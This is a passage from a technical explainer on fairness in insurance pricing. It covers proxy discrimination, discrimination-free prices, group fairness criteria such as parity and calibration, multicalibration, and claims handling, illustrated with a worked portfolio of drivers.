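The word "inevitable" is accurate when the trait still predicts losses after the model has used every permitted factor. If it doesn't, omitting the trait creates no proxy effect, however closely the other factors correlate with it. The argument doesn't depend on AI, since a GLM with one rating factor produces the gap of 220 in the worked portfolio. Large datasets matter because they reveal the trait more accurately. Text is especially revealing, so an insurer that feeds whole application letters into a pricing model may give it many more clues to a customer's sex or ethnicity than a form with 20 boxes would.

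Prince and Schwarcz consider proxies troubling because laws against using predictive traits mainly aim to prevent certain outcomes. Someone with a dangerous gene gains little from a ban on genetic pricing if a model raises their premium by the same amount because they visited a support group's website. This argument is persuasive for genes and health. It is weaker when the objection to using a trait is that it demeans people, and they accept that proxies largely avoid that harm because customers seldom know about them.

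### How occupation picks up the group's effect

The unawareness price is the best prediction of loss from permitted factors alone. It looks as if the trait plays no part in it, but Lindholm and colleagues show that it can always be rewritten as

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × P(d | X)

As before, P(d | X) is the share of people with rating factors X who have trait d. The price is therefore an average of the groups' expected losses, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same rating factors. In the worked portfolio:

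- other jobs: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440
- construction: 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 700 = 660

Group B makes up 80% of construction workers and 20% of other drivers. Being in group B adds 200 to expected loss, so the difference in shares adds 200 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 120 to the gap between construction workers and other drivers. An insurer that had never recorded anyone's group would set the same prices, because past claims already include the effect of group membership.

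Better data bring the prices closer to those the ban was meant to stop. Suppose the insurer buys shopping records that indicate a driver's group correctly 95% of the time and have no other connection with crashes. Among drivers outside construction, the unawareness price would become 403 for those whose records point to group A and 565 for those whose records point to group B. For construction workers, the prices would be 535 and 697. Most drivers would pay within a few pounds of the actuarially fair prices of 400, 500, 600 and 700, even though the model still had no group column.

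Leaving out the trait can also hide a real risk. If the occupations were reversed, so that 80% of group A and 20% of group B worked in construction, the unawareness price would be 540 for construction workers and 560 for everyone else. Construction workers would pay 20 less even though their job adds 100 to their expected loss, because most of them would belong to group A, which has fewer losses.

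### The discrimination-free price

To remove the proxy effect, Lindholm and colleagues change one part of the formula. They replace P(d | X), which varies with a driver's rating factors, with a set of weights P\*(d) that is the same for everyone:

Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × P\*(d)

The discrimination-free price is a weighted average across the groups, and the natural weights are each group's share of the whole portfolio, here one half each. Drivers outside construction then pay 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500, and construction workers pay 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 700 = 600. The gap is now 100, the amount that construction work adds within each group.

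The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had proposed essentially the same remedy in 2011, and Prince and Schwarcz recommend it. An insurer first fits its model with the trait included, so that occupation no longer has to stand in for group. It then calculates everyone's premium as if they had the population's average value of the trait. In the worked portfolio, each driver counts as half a member of group B and pays 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 500, plus 100 for construction work. (This shortcut works for models that add their effects. For others, the insurer should calculate a price for each group and average the prices.)

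| Class | Drivers | Expected loss | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, not in construction | 400 | 400 | 440 | 500 |
| A, in construction | 100 | 500 | 660 | 600 |
| B, not in construction | 100 | 600 | 440 | 500 |
| B, in construction | 400 | 700 | 660 | 600 |

Construction workers each pay 60 less than under the unawareness price, and other drivers each pay 60 more. Those paying more include the 100 drivers in group B who don't work in construction, and the groups' average premiums still differ by 60. The name "discrimination-free" therefore overstates what the method does. It works the same way whichever group has the higher losses, and Lindholm and colleagues say it isn't meant to correct historical or current injustices.

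The new prices are also less accurate. Under the unawareness price, 800 of the 1,000 drivers paid within 40 of their expected loss, but now every driver pays exactly 100 too much or too little. Group A's drivers outside construction pay 25% more than they cost, up from 10%, so they have more reason to leave. Anyone who objects to proxy discrimination has to accept this drop in accuracy, because it comes from no longer using occupation to infer group.

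### Collecting the trait in order to remove it

An insurer can calculate the unawareness price without knowing anyone's group, but the discrimination-free price requires separate estimates for groups A and B. So an insurer that wants to stop race from affecting its prices has to collect data on race. Customers may not want to provide it, and the law may forbid the insurer to hold it. Prince and Schwarcz also worry that a firm that learns how well a trait predicts claims will be tempted to use it, and that measuring people by race could itself insult their dignity.

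However, an insurer doesn't need to know the trait for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues treated incomplete data as one of the most serious practical problems in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, and proposed a solution in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022). They designed a neural network that takes only permitted factors as inputs and produces a separate expected loss for each possible value of the trait. During training, it also learns to predict the trait for customers who haven't disclosed it. On invented data, it was about as accurate as a conventional network when every customer's trait was known, and far more accurate when much of this information was missing. But the insurer has to infer people's traits, which some customers may dislike as much as being asked.

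An insurer can also work with answers that are deliberately unreliable. Suppose each driver in the worked portfolio reports their true group with probability 0.8 and the other group with probability 0.2. Nobody can then be sure of any individual's group, but the averages are still recoverable:

1. Among the 500 construction workers, about 160 will report group A, with total expected losses of 96,000. The other 340 will report group B, with 234,000.
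2. The first total consists of 80% of group A's true losses and 20% of group B's, and the second consists of the remaining 20% and 80%.
3. Solving these two equations gives 50,000 for group A and 280,000 for group B. Doing the same for the number of drivers gives 100 and 400, so the averages are 500 and 700, as they should be.

An insurer that treated the reports as accurate would charge 456 and 644, which would leave most of the proxy effect in place. Actual claims vary far more than in this example, so the noise also increases the amount of data the insurer needs.

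*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) develops methods of this kind for pricing models in general, whether or not the error rate is known. A trusted third party holds the privatised answers. The insurer sends it claims and permitted factors, which the insurer can disguise first, and the third party fits the model and returns the prices. This protects individuals well but only partly addresses the worry about temptation, because in the basic version the insurer also gets back separate prices for each group and so learns how much the trait matters.

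Some rating classes have no data on one of the protected groups. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a rating factor that records whether someone has a degree from a girls' college. No men have one, so there is no data for estimating men's expected loss in that class. The insurer could drop the factor, or it could assume, without being able to check, that the difference between men and women is the same as in other classes. A milder form of the problem arises whenever permitted factors reveal the trait almost perfectly, so the remedy is least reliable where proxy discrimination is worst.

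### Choosing the weights and balancing the total

The discrimination-free price depends on the weights P\*, and no fact about the customers determines what they should be. Giving group A all the weight would set the prices for the two occupations at 400 and 500, while giving it all to group B would set them at 600 and 700. The gap between occupations stays at 100 because the effects of group and occupation are additive in this example, so the weights here affect only the total the insurer collects. With equal weights, it collects 550,000, which equals the drivers' expected cost.

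That balance is unusual, because effects multiply in most GLMs. Suppose construction work raises losses by 25% and membership of group B raises them by 50%, so that group B's construction workers cost 750 each instead of 700. With equal weights, construction workers pay 625 and everyone else pays 500, which brings in only 562,500 against expected losses of 570,000.

The imbalance is a real defect, but it is usually easy to repair. Lindholm and colleagues suggest three ways to make up a shortfall. An insurer can add the same amount to every premium, in this case 7.50, or raise all premiums by the same percentage, which gives about 507 and 633. It can also choose weights that balance the total while staying as close as possible to the groups' actual shares. In this example, giving group B a weight of 53.3% instead of 50% produces the same prices as the percentage increase, but the two methods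 can differ in more complicated portfolios. In Lindholm and colleagues' own example, on smoking in health insurance, the weight on women only had to rise from 44.8% to 48.3%.

Deciding which population the weights should describe is harder. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* points out that an insurer's finances depend on its current customers, while a regulator may care about everyone to whom the prices will apply. If group B made up 30% of drivers nationally, national weights would give prices of 460 and 560 and leave this insurer 40,000 short. Weights based on the insurer's own portfolio avoid the shortfall but make each driver's premium depend on how many members of each group the insurer attracts. Using national weights and raising every premium to cover the shortfall seems a reasonable compromise, because an insurer that drove away group B would not benefit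 from a lower weight on it.

### Which effects of the trait should go?

Lindholm and colleagues also give their formula a causal interpretation. Suppose group affects losses both directly and by influencing who works in construction. If someone assigned drivers to jobs at random, group could no longer influence occupation, and any difference in average losses between occupations would be due to the work itself. Under these assumptions, the average loss would be 500 or 600, depending on the job, the same as the discrimination-free price.

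The formula therefore removes the direct effect of group but keeps the effect of construction work, even for a driver who works in construction because of their group. People disagree about whether it should keep that effect. A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, requires that the premium would be the same if the protected trait were different. *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) includes it among its criteria. Suppose office employers had long refused to hire members of group B. A construction worker from group B would probably have an office job and pay 500 if they had been born into group A, so the discrimination-free price of 600 fails this standard. With occupation as the only rating factor, the simplest price that meets it is 550 for everyone.

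Other researchers divide the trait's influence into paths and remove only the unfair ones. Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott apply this approach to insurance premiums. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a "resolving variable", a factor that the trait influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If occupation is a resolving variable, the prices of 500 and 600 are fair. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) calls the choice of paths a "domain specific issue", so an insurer can't make that choice from a causal diagram alone.

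In practice, an insurer can more easily defend keeping the effect of occupation, because it can gather evidence that construction work leads to more crashes but can hardly establish why each customer works in construction. A government that wants to compensate people for discrimination in hiring has more direct ways to do so. The stricter standard is still useful because it draws attention to the fact that a factor can both cause losses and carry the effects of an injustice.

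Counterfactual fairness can require an insurer to use the protected trait. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes a car insurer that can't observe aggressive driving, which causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but for reasons unrelated to how they drive. If the insurer prices by colour alone, it will overestimate how aggressively they drive. In a simple linear version of the example, including race in the model corrects this, because a red car then counts for less when its owner belongs to that race. But owners of red cars would then pay different prices depending on their race, which anti-classification forbids. Under the discrimination-free price they would pay the same, which would leave some of the unfairness in place.

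All these causal methods need assumptions that insurers can seldom verify. In *Insurance Pricing* (2023), Lindholm and colleagues accept that insurers rarely observe every risk factor or fully understand how the factors affect one another. Without that information, their formula loses its causal interpretation, but they argue it still stops permitted factors from standing in for the trait. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs to make the competing definitions explicit, which at least clarifies where people disagree.

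Prince and Schwarcz discuss a less demanding rule that would require insurers to give regulators a plausible causal explanation for each factor. A life insurer that analyses applicants' photographs could explain that stained teeth suggest smoking, but would struggle to explain why hairstyle matters. The rule would catch the most arbitrary proxies but not the 120 that enters through occupation, because there is a very good causal explanation for charging construction workers more.

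### Measuring the size of the effect

Insurers need to know whether a proxy effect is large enough to justify these complications. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, measure it for each customer as "proxy vulnerability", the unawareness price minus a premium that controls for the trait. In the worked portfolio, it is 660 − 600 = 60 for construction workers and 440 − 500 = −60 for everyone else. This is more useful to an actuary than a single score for the whole portfolio because it is in money and shows which customers are affected.

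A single score does make models easier to compare, though. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose one based on sensitivity analysis, which studies how much a result depends on each input. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, their measure is zero if and only if a price avoids proxy discrimination, and no earlier method has this property. A simple score of this kind is the share of the variance in premiums that no discrimination-free price could reproduce. The unawareness prices in the worked portfolio have a variance of 110² = 12,100 and differ by 60 from the closest discrimination-free prices. The score is therefore 60² / 12,100 = 3,600 / 12,100, or about 30%.

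Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define a price as free from discrimination if a small change in the distribution of the protected trait would not affect it. To find such a price, they adjust the probabilities in the insurer's loss model as little as possible to meet this condition. With several protected traits, a solution may not exist, so they also show how to combine separate solutions for each trait.

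Their method also keeps expected losses unchanged for people with the same permitted factors, to avoid cross-subsidies. This condition severely limits what it can do about proxies. Construction workers' expected loss would stay at 660, so a premium equal to expected loss would still include the whole proxy effect. The method can change only the extra amount an insurer charges for the risk of unusually large losses. An insurer that wants to remove the 120 has to accept some cross-subsidy, whatever method it uses.

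### Credit-based insurance scores

American car and home insurers routinely use credit-based insurance scores, which predict people's insurance claims from information in their credit reports, such as missed payments and debts. Critics say the scores stand in for race and income, and Prince and Schwarcz consider this plausible for two reasons. Poor and minority customers tend to have lower scores, so using the scores almost certainly affects them more. The scores might also predict claims partly because they reveal income, for example if poorer people are more likely to claim for a loss only slightly above their deductible. Insurers reply that people who are careful with money are also careful drivers.

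In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of car insurance that tested the proxy theory for credit scores in much the way Pope and Sydnor later recommended. It compared models with and without controls for race, ethnicity and income. Without the controls, using credit scores raised the average predicted risk of African-American customers by 10.0% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. With the controls, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%, so only 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points came from the scores acting as proxies. The Commission also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between racial groups.

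This finding favored insurers on the narrow question of proxies. But most of the extra cost to black customers remained after the correction, and the study could not establish why the scores predict claims. People who object to the 8.9% need a different argument. They could argue that credit records reflect past discrimination in jobs and lending, or that the groups' average premiums should be equal. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented from the report, in part because insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

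Later research on income supports the same conclusion. In a 2017 article, Darcy Steeg Morris, Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum found that one insurer's use of credit-based scores didn't disadvantage poorer customers, so the scores were not acting as a proxy for income. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the proxy theory is plausible but lacks empirical support. However, a study of one insurer is weak evidence about the many others that use different scores and combinations of rating factors.

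In a 2026 study, Côté and colleagues treat credit score as the trait to protect, as Ontario's rules for car insurance do. Their data cover about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with 16 permitted factors describing the driver, the car and the area. About 40% of the sample counted as high credit risks. If a regulator only told insurers to leave credit scores out, the other factors would still partly reveal who had poor credit. Most customers might pay slightly less than they would at a price free of proxy effects, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15% to 30% too much. For someone whose premium should have been $190, the average yearly claim cost in the data, that would mean an extra $29 to $57.

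The Québec figures compare two estimated premiums, not prices customers paid, so they don't show that an insurer overcharged anyone. But they are a better guide to modern pricing than the 2007 study in that they measure the effect on individual customers. Some customers may pay 20% too much even when the average proxy effect is about 1%, and an insurer that checks only the average will not find them.

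## Equality between groups: parity, calibration and their conflicts

An insurer can remove every proxy effect and still charge one group more than another. In the worked portfolio, drivers in group A pay an average discrimination-free price of 520 and those in group B pay 580, because more of group B works in construction. Some people would accept this gap, since construction workers do cost more to insure. Others judge prices by their effect on disadvantaged groups, whatever data went into them, and think the difference of 60 still needs a justification.

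### Judging prices by their results

*Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, by Xin and Huang, quotes a question that the American consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum put to state insurance regulators in 2020: if insurers may not deliberately discriminate by race, why may they use practices that have the same effect? A driver who pays an extra 60 is 60 poorer whether or not anyone intended it. Outsiders can also check results more easily than intentions or the inner workings of a model.

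A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra support by using their costs as a measure of their needs. It favoured white patients, and fewer black patients got the support they needed. An insurer's expected loss is also a forecast of costs, so a group that gets too little treatment can look cheap to insure.

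The legal form of this view is disparate impact, a doctrine that American courts developed in employment cases. Other countries have similar laws against indirect discrimination. Xin and Huang list the usual elements: a practice looks neutral and applies to everyone, it is connected with a protected trait, and it treats people with that trait unfairly or disproportionately. They report that consumer advocates and some regulators want to apply the American doctrine to insurance.

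Disparate impact law allows some gaps. An employer can defend a test that fewer women pass by showing that the job requires what it tests. An insurer with the same defence could probably justify the gap of 60, because construction work leads to more crashes. The gap of 132 under the unawareness price would be harder to defend, since 72 of it comes from occupation acting as a proxy for group. The law would then lead to something like the discrimination-free price, whereas people who reject that defence want equal averages.

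### Four criteria for a premium

Computer scientists developed most group criteria for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant parole. A premium is an amount of money, so the versions below compare averages. As before, f is the premium, Y is the loss and D is the group.

- Demographic parity: E[f | D = A] = E[f | D = B]. Both groups pay the same on average.
- Conditional demographic parity: E[f | L, D = A] = E[f | L, D = B]. Both groups pay the same on average among people with the same legitimate rating factors, L.
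- Separation, also called equalized odds: E[f | Y, D = A] = E[f | Y, D = B]. Both groups pay the same on average among people who turn out to have the same losses.
- Calibration within groups, also called sufficiency: E[Y | f, D = A] = E[Y | f, D = B]. Both groups have the same average loss among people who pay the same premium.

Stricter versions of demographic parity compare the whole distribution of premiums across groups. If everyone in group A paid 550, while half of group B paid 300 and the other half 800, the averages would match but strict demographic parity would fail.

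Conditional demographic parity depends almost entirely on which factors count as legitimate. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) points out that it becomes demographic parity if none do. If every permitted factor counts, an insurer can satisfy it by leaving out the protected trait. The criterion is useful for stating a compromise, but people who disagree about whether construction work should affect the price will disagree, for the same reasons, about whether it is a legitimate factor.

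### The worked portfolio under each criterion

| Pricing | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Average loss among drivers who pay the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Actuarially fair | 420 | 680 | 260 | Equals the premium; no premium is common to both groups |
| Unawareness | 484 | 616 | 132 | At 440: A 400, B 600. At 660: A 500, B 700 |
| Discrimination-free | 520 | 580 | 60 | At 500: A 400, B 600. At 600: A 500, B 700 |
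| Community rate | 550 | 550 | 0 | At 550: A 420, B 680 |

Boonen and colleagues measure disparity by dividing one group's average premium by the other's. Dividing group A's average by group B's gives 0.62, 0.79, 0.90 and 1 for the four price lists.

Only the community rate achieves demographic parity, and only the actuarially fair prices are calibrated within groups. These prices meet the calibration condition rather easily, because only group A pays 400 or 500 and only group B pays 600 or 700, so there is no premium at which to compare the groups. But they also meet a stronger condition, that each group's average loss at every premium it pays equals that premium.

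In this example, premiums set without using group could not be calibrated within groups. Both groups work in both occupations, so every premium would apply to some drivers from each group. Among drivers charged the same premium, those from group A would cost at most 500 on average and those from group B at least 600. Calibration within groups therefore conflicts with a ban on using the trait when the trait has its own effect on losses.

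The exceptions require a coincidence. Suppose construction work added 300 to expected loss instead of 100, and five-sixths of group A but one-sixth of group B worked in construction. Both groups would then cost 650 on average, so a flat price of 650 would satisfy both calibration within groups and demographic parity without using group membership.

The stronger condition, that each group's average loss equals the premium at every price, also conflicts with demographic parity. Under that condition, each group's average premium equals its average loss, here 420 and 680, but parity requires equal average premiums. An insurer can therefore meet both only if the groups have the same average loss. Calibration within groups alone can coexist with parity, because an insurer that never charges members of the two groups the same premium satisfies calibration automatically.

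Even prices that match every driver's expected loss can fail separation. Suppose again that every crash costs 10,000 and nobody has more than one a year. Among the drivers who crash, the actuarially fair premiums average 424 in group A and 682 in group B. The group A average is lower because most of the crashes in that group involve people who were unlikely to crash and so had low premiums. Of the four price lists, only the community rate satisfies separation.

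The two compromise prices therefore fail demographic parity, separation and calibration within groups. Both groups pay the same within each occupation, so the prices satisfy conditional demographic parity if occupation counts as a legitimate factor.

### The case for calibration

Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi argue that calibration within groups is the right fairness criterion for private insurance, provided the insurance involves only chance solidarity, with no duty to subsidise higher risks. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) follows their analysis.

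They reject separation because drivers buy insurance to share the cost of crashes, whoever turns out to have them. Separation sorts people by whether they crashed, which is the luck that the pool exists to share. It also uses information that nobody has when the insurer sets the premium.

Their argument against demographic parity starts from the principle of treating like cases alike, with "like" meaning equal in risk. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If low risks pay l and high risks pay h whatever their group, equal averages require

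(2l + h) / 3 = (l + 2h) / 3

which is true only when l = h. Parity therefore forces the insurer either to treat equal risks differently or to charge everyone the same. Baumann and Loi think adverse selection would stop a competing private insurer from sustaining a flat price, so they conclude that parity has to go.

The case for calibration within groups is that people who pay the same premium should get equally valuable cover, whichever group they belong to. If men and women both pay 800 but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the insurer is like a baker who gives men twice as much bread for the same price. Premiums don't have to equal expected losses, so calibration would still hold if the insurer charged everyone 50% more than their expected claims. The criterion is also testable, because an insurer can compare the average claims of large groups, although it can never observe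 one person's risk.

The bread comparison depends on what the customer is buying. Two drivers who pay 550 for identical policies have bought the same protection against the same bills, so someone who favours a flat price can say they got the same loaf. On that view, group B's higher expected claims show that its members need insurance more, but not that they get a better deal.

Calibration also permits more than Baumann and Loi's argument might suggest. An insurer would satisfy calibration by charging every driver in group A 420 and every driver in group B 680, ignoring occupation. Prices based only on a protected trait can therefore meet a criterion meant to rule out group discrimination. The test is good at detecting groups that an insurer overcharges relative to their claims, but it can't show that the rating factors are acceptable.

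### An innocent price that fails

Insurers can fail group fairness tests without doing anything that looks discriminatory. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example with two permitted factors and a protected trait. The first factor determines the average claim, and the second affects only how widely claims vary around that average. Once an insurer knows both factors, knowing the trait does not improve its predictions of claims.

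The obvious premium is the average claim given the first factor. It has no proxy effect, and an insurer that knew the trait would charge the same. But in this invented portfolio, the trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the first factor and 0.9 with the second, so the premium is related to the trait and fails demographic parity. It also fails separation and strict calibration, because the trait still helps predict how much claims vary among people who pay the same premium.

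The example is much weaker against Baumann and Loi's criterion, which compares only average losses. In this portfolio, people who pay the same premium have the same average loss whatever their trait, so the price meets the criterion. Lindholm and colleagues themselves suggest looking for weaker forms of the criteria that don't depend on the whole distribution.

Their objection to parity is more serious. Another insurer could sell the same product to customers among whom the first factor is unrelated to the trait. It would satisfy parity while charging the same price that parity forbids the first insurer to charge. A regulator that enforced parity company by company would have to bar one insurer from using a sound rating factor while allowing its competitor to use it.

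Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, prove that a price can avoid proxy discrimination without meeting any of the three main group criteria, and that a price that achieves demographic parity can still discriminate by proxy. They also give an example of a price that satisfies the strict versions of parity, separation and calibration while using the protected trait directly.

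Removing a proxy effect can also widen the gap between groups' average prices. Suppose the occupations in the worked portfolio were reversed, so that 80% of group A and 20% of group B work in construction. The unawareness prices of 540 and 560 would then produce a gap of only 12. The discrimination-free prices would be 600 for construction workers and 500 for everyone else, so group A would pay 580 on average and group B 520. The gap would grow to 60 because the proxy effect would no longer mask most of the difference in occupation.

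Some researchers enforce parity by adjusting the rating factors or the finished premiums until they no longer vary with the trait. Lindholm and colleagues object that the adjustment usually depends on each customer's trait. In the original portfolio, the most accurate break-even prices with equal group averages add 130 to every actuarially fair premium in group A and subtract 130 from every one in group B. Construction workers in group A would pay 630 against an expected cost of 500, while those in group B would pay 570 against an expected cost of 700. That is direct discrimination on any ordinary understanding. The prices would still satisfy calibration within groups, because no premium is charged in both groups. An insurer that wanted parity without using group membership would have to charge everyone 550.

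### What defenders of parity can say

A defender of parity can accept all of this and reply that the examples are about a different question. Avoiding proxy discrimination concerns how an insurer sets a price, while parity concerns who bears the cost, so a price can satisfy one and fail the other. *What is fair?* accepts that the concepts address different problems, and its examples mainly count against using parity as a quick fix for proxy discrimination.

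Baumann and Loi also assume what is in dispute when they set risk solidarity aside. Someone who thinks low-risk drivers should help pay for high-risk ones won't accept that assumption. Adverse selection is also a smaller threat when the same rule binds every insurer. Boonen and colleagues cite Irish private health insurance, where community rating means everyone on a plan pays the same premium. These objections work only where there is an independent case for sharing risks.

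Another reply is that claims are not a neutral baseline. Prices that match losses pass the calibration test even if group B's extra losses come from neglected roads, or if the insurer underpays group B's claims and lowers the group's premiums to match. A demographic parity test would at least reveal the higher premiums in the first case, but an insurer could pass it by underpaying group B's claims enough to equalize average premiums.

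The most practical reply is to treat a gap as a reason to investigate, much as disparate impact law does. The insurer then has to explain the gap and look for a less harmful way to price the risk, but does not necessarily have to eliminate the gap. A regulator still has to decide how large a gap should prompt an investigation. It could also measure the gap across everyone who might buy the product, which would reduce the arbitrary differences between insurers that *What is fair?* criticizes.

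Using parity this way is easier to defend than using it as a pricing formula, partly because equal averages can hide losses within the group they are supposed to help. In the worked portfolio, replacing the unawareness price with the community rate lowers the price by 110 for each of group B's construction workers but raises it by 110 for each of the group's other 100 drivers. Baumann also reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

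### Multicalibrated premiums

For insurers that may use the trait, Denuit and colleagues turn calibration into a way of correcting prices. A premium is multicalibrated if, within every group, the people who pay it have average losses equal to it:

E[Y | f = p, D = d] = p for every premium p and every group d.

Each group of customers paying the same amount then covers its own claims. In practice few people pay exactly the same premium, so the method works with bands:

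1. Sort policies by their current premium into ten bands, and divide each band by group.
2. Calculate how far claims exceed or fall short of premiums, on average, in each group within each band.
3. Move the premiums a fifth of the way towards closing the difference. For small groups, rely more on the difference for the whole band.
4. Sort the policies again and repeat until no correction is larger than 1% of the premium.

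Giving less weight to a small group's own claims is sensible, because a few large losses can distort its average. But the estimates for small minorities are then corrected least by their own claims, and these may be the estimates an insurer most needs to check.

Denuit and colleagues tested multicalibration on 677,991 French motor policies, using the age of the car in place of a sensitive trait. The premiums from their first model were too low in the highest premium bands. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores the groups, fixed the overall error but left clear differences between owners of newer and older cars who paid similar premiums. Multicalibration removed most of those differences.

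Multicalibration also improved accuracy. A standard measure of prediction error for claim counts fell from 36,311 to 33,883 after ordinary recalibration and to 33,780 after multicalibration, so most of the gain came from the ordinary step. But the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks customers by risk, worsened from 0.724 after ordinary recalibration to 0.688 after multicalibration.

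Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, but multicalibration can avoid this because it adds information about the group. Fully correcting the unawareness prices in the worked portfolio would restore the prices of 400, 500, 600 and 700. Fully correcting the community rate would give 420 for group A and 680 for group B. Both results are multicalibrated, but they treat construction workers very differently.

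Denuit and colleagues recognise that the method doesn't suit traits an insurer may not use. The corrected premium depends on the trait unless people who pay the same premium already have the same average loss in every group, which is rare. A European insurer that multicalibrated its car insurance prices by sex would generally charge men and women differently again.

### How alike can price classes be?

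A regulator might care more about how much a price list separates the groups than about average premiums. In October 2026, Wiebke Hansen, Stefan Weber and Mario Wüthrich proved how far an insurer can reduce this separation without moving premiums away from risk. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* measures the separation by comparing the mix of groups in different tariff classes, the sets of customers who pay the same price. The score is the average squared distance between the mixes in two randomly chosen customers' classes. A score of zero means that every class has the same mix, which gives strict demographic parity.

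In the worked portfolio, the actuarially fair prices score 1 because each class contains only one group. Classes based on occupation score 0.36, and a flat price scores 0.

The proof uses the fact that an insurer can merge customers with the same expected loss into one class without making anyone's premium less accurate. Merging either lowers the score, by making the classes more alike, or leaves it unchanged. The threshold is the score once each level of expected loss has a single class. Lowering the score further requires putting people with different expected losses into the same class and charging at least some of them the wrong amount. The threshold is zero only if expected loss and group are statistically independent.

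Hansen and colleagues also calculated a minimum cost below the threshold. When the insurer's customers match the population that the regulator cares about, the average squared pricing error is at least

(δ² / 4) × (threshold − score)

where δ is the smallest difference between two levels of expected loss. In the worked portfolio, δ is 100 and the threshold is 1. Suppose the insurer merges group A's construction workers, who cost 500, with group B's other drivers, who cost 600, and charges them all 550. The score falls to 0.8. The average squared error rises from 0 to 500, which is exactly the minimum the formula allows.

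That merger has the smallest possible squared error, but the insurer has to know each driver's group to carry it out. If the insurer is allowed to use only occupation, it gets a score of 0.36 with a squared error of 6,400, four times the minimum for that score. The theorem therefore gives a lower limit on the error, and a ban on using the trait can make the actual error much higher.

The proof comes with an invented motor insurance study. It has three groups of equal size, with average expected losses of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. Each person's expected loss is at one of eight levels between 88 and 116, and every group includes people at all eight levels. The study starts with one price for each level and then merges neighbouring levels to give four, three and two prices.

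| Number of prices | Difference in group mix | Average squared error | Lowest-risk group's premium minus its cost | Highest-risk group's premium minus its cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 3.97 | +0.20 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 8.43 | +0.47 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 19.05 | +1.07 | −1.12 |

The threshold is 0.116, and every step below it makes prices less accurate. With two prices, the typical error is about 4.4, or roughly 4% of the average premium. The difference in group mix has fallen by 42%, but the gap between the average premiums of the lowest-risk and highest-risk groups has narrowed by only 28%, from 7.72 to 5.54. A regulator that wants equal average premiums would therefore overestimate its progress if it relied on the 42% figure.

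Someone who opposes subsidies between groups would object to the last two columns, because the lowest-risk group now pays more than it costs. The insurer could try to correct this with surcharges on some classes and rebates for others, so that each group pays its expected cost on average. With four prices, this raises the squared error only slightly, from 3.97 to 4.20. With three prices, the error rises from 8.43 to 9.90. With two prices, the correction is impossible because no pair of prices matches the average costs of all three groups, and even the closest attempt raises the squared error to 26.72.

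## Fairness in claims handling

An insurer sets a premium before anyone knows who will crash, so it has to rely on averages. After a crash, it can inspect the car. Its task is then to work out what it owes one driver who has already paid, rather than to predict what a class of drivers will cost.

### What the insurer owes a claimant

The contractual conception of fairness is the view that a claim should depend only on the policy and the loss. For a simple car policy, the payment on a covered claim is

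payment = min(loss, limit) − deductible

Suppose two drivers in the worked portfolio each do 10,000 of damage, and both have policies with a limit of 30,000 and a deductible of 500. The insurer owes each of them 9,500, even if one paid a premium of 400 and the other 700, because the formula doesn't include premium, occupation or group. The conception also covers how the insurer treats people while handling their claims, since 9,500 next week is worth more than 9,500 after eight months of phone calls.

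Actuarial fairness gives no further guidance at this stage. The driver who paid 700 has already paid for belonging to a class that crashes more often, and a smaller payout would charge that driver twice for the same risk. Solidarity gives little reason to change the amount either. A handler who pays a poor claimant 12,000 for 10,000 of damage gives away 2,000 that other members paid in for something else. But an insurer can reasonably consider need when deciding which claims to handle first, for example by sending the first adjuster after a storm to a family that has lost its roof.

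Anti-classification is easier to defend in claims than in pricing. Insurers that priced by sex could at least show that sex predicted losses, whereas a homeowner's race tells a handler nothing about whether hail hit the roof. (Medical claims are a partial exception, because a patient's sex can affect which treatment they need.)

The group fairness criteria also apply differently to claims than to premiums. Demographic parity would require equal average payments even if one group had worse crashes. Separation, which compares people with the same actual losses, is much more attractive for claims. Baumann and Loi rejected it for premiums because nobody knows the losses in advance and because the pool exists to share the luck of who has them. Neither objection applies to a claim for hail damage, for example, because the decision should depend on whether the damage is real. So among valid claims,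 an insurer should pay each group equally often, equally fully and equally fast. However, an insurer's records show which claims it accepted, which is not quite the same as which claims were valid.

### Can a group's fraud rate justify slower payment?

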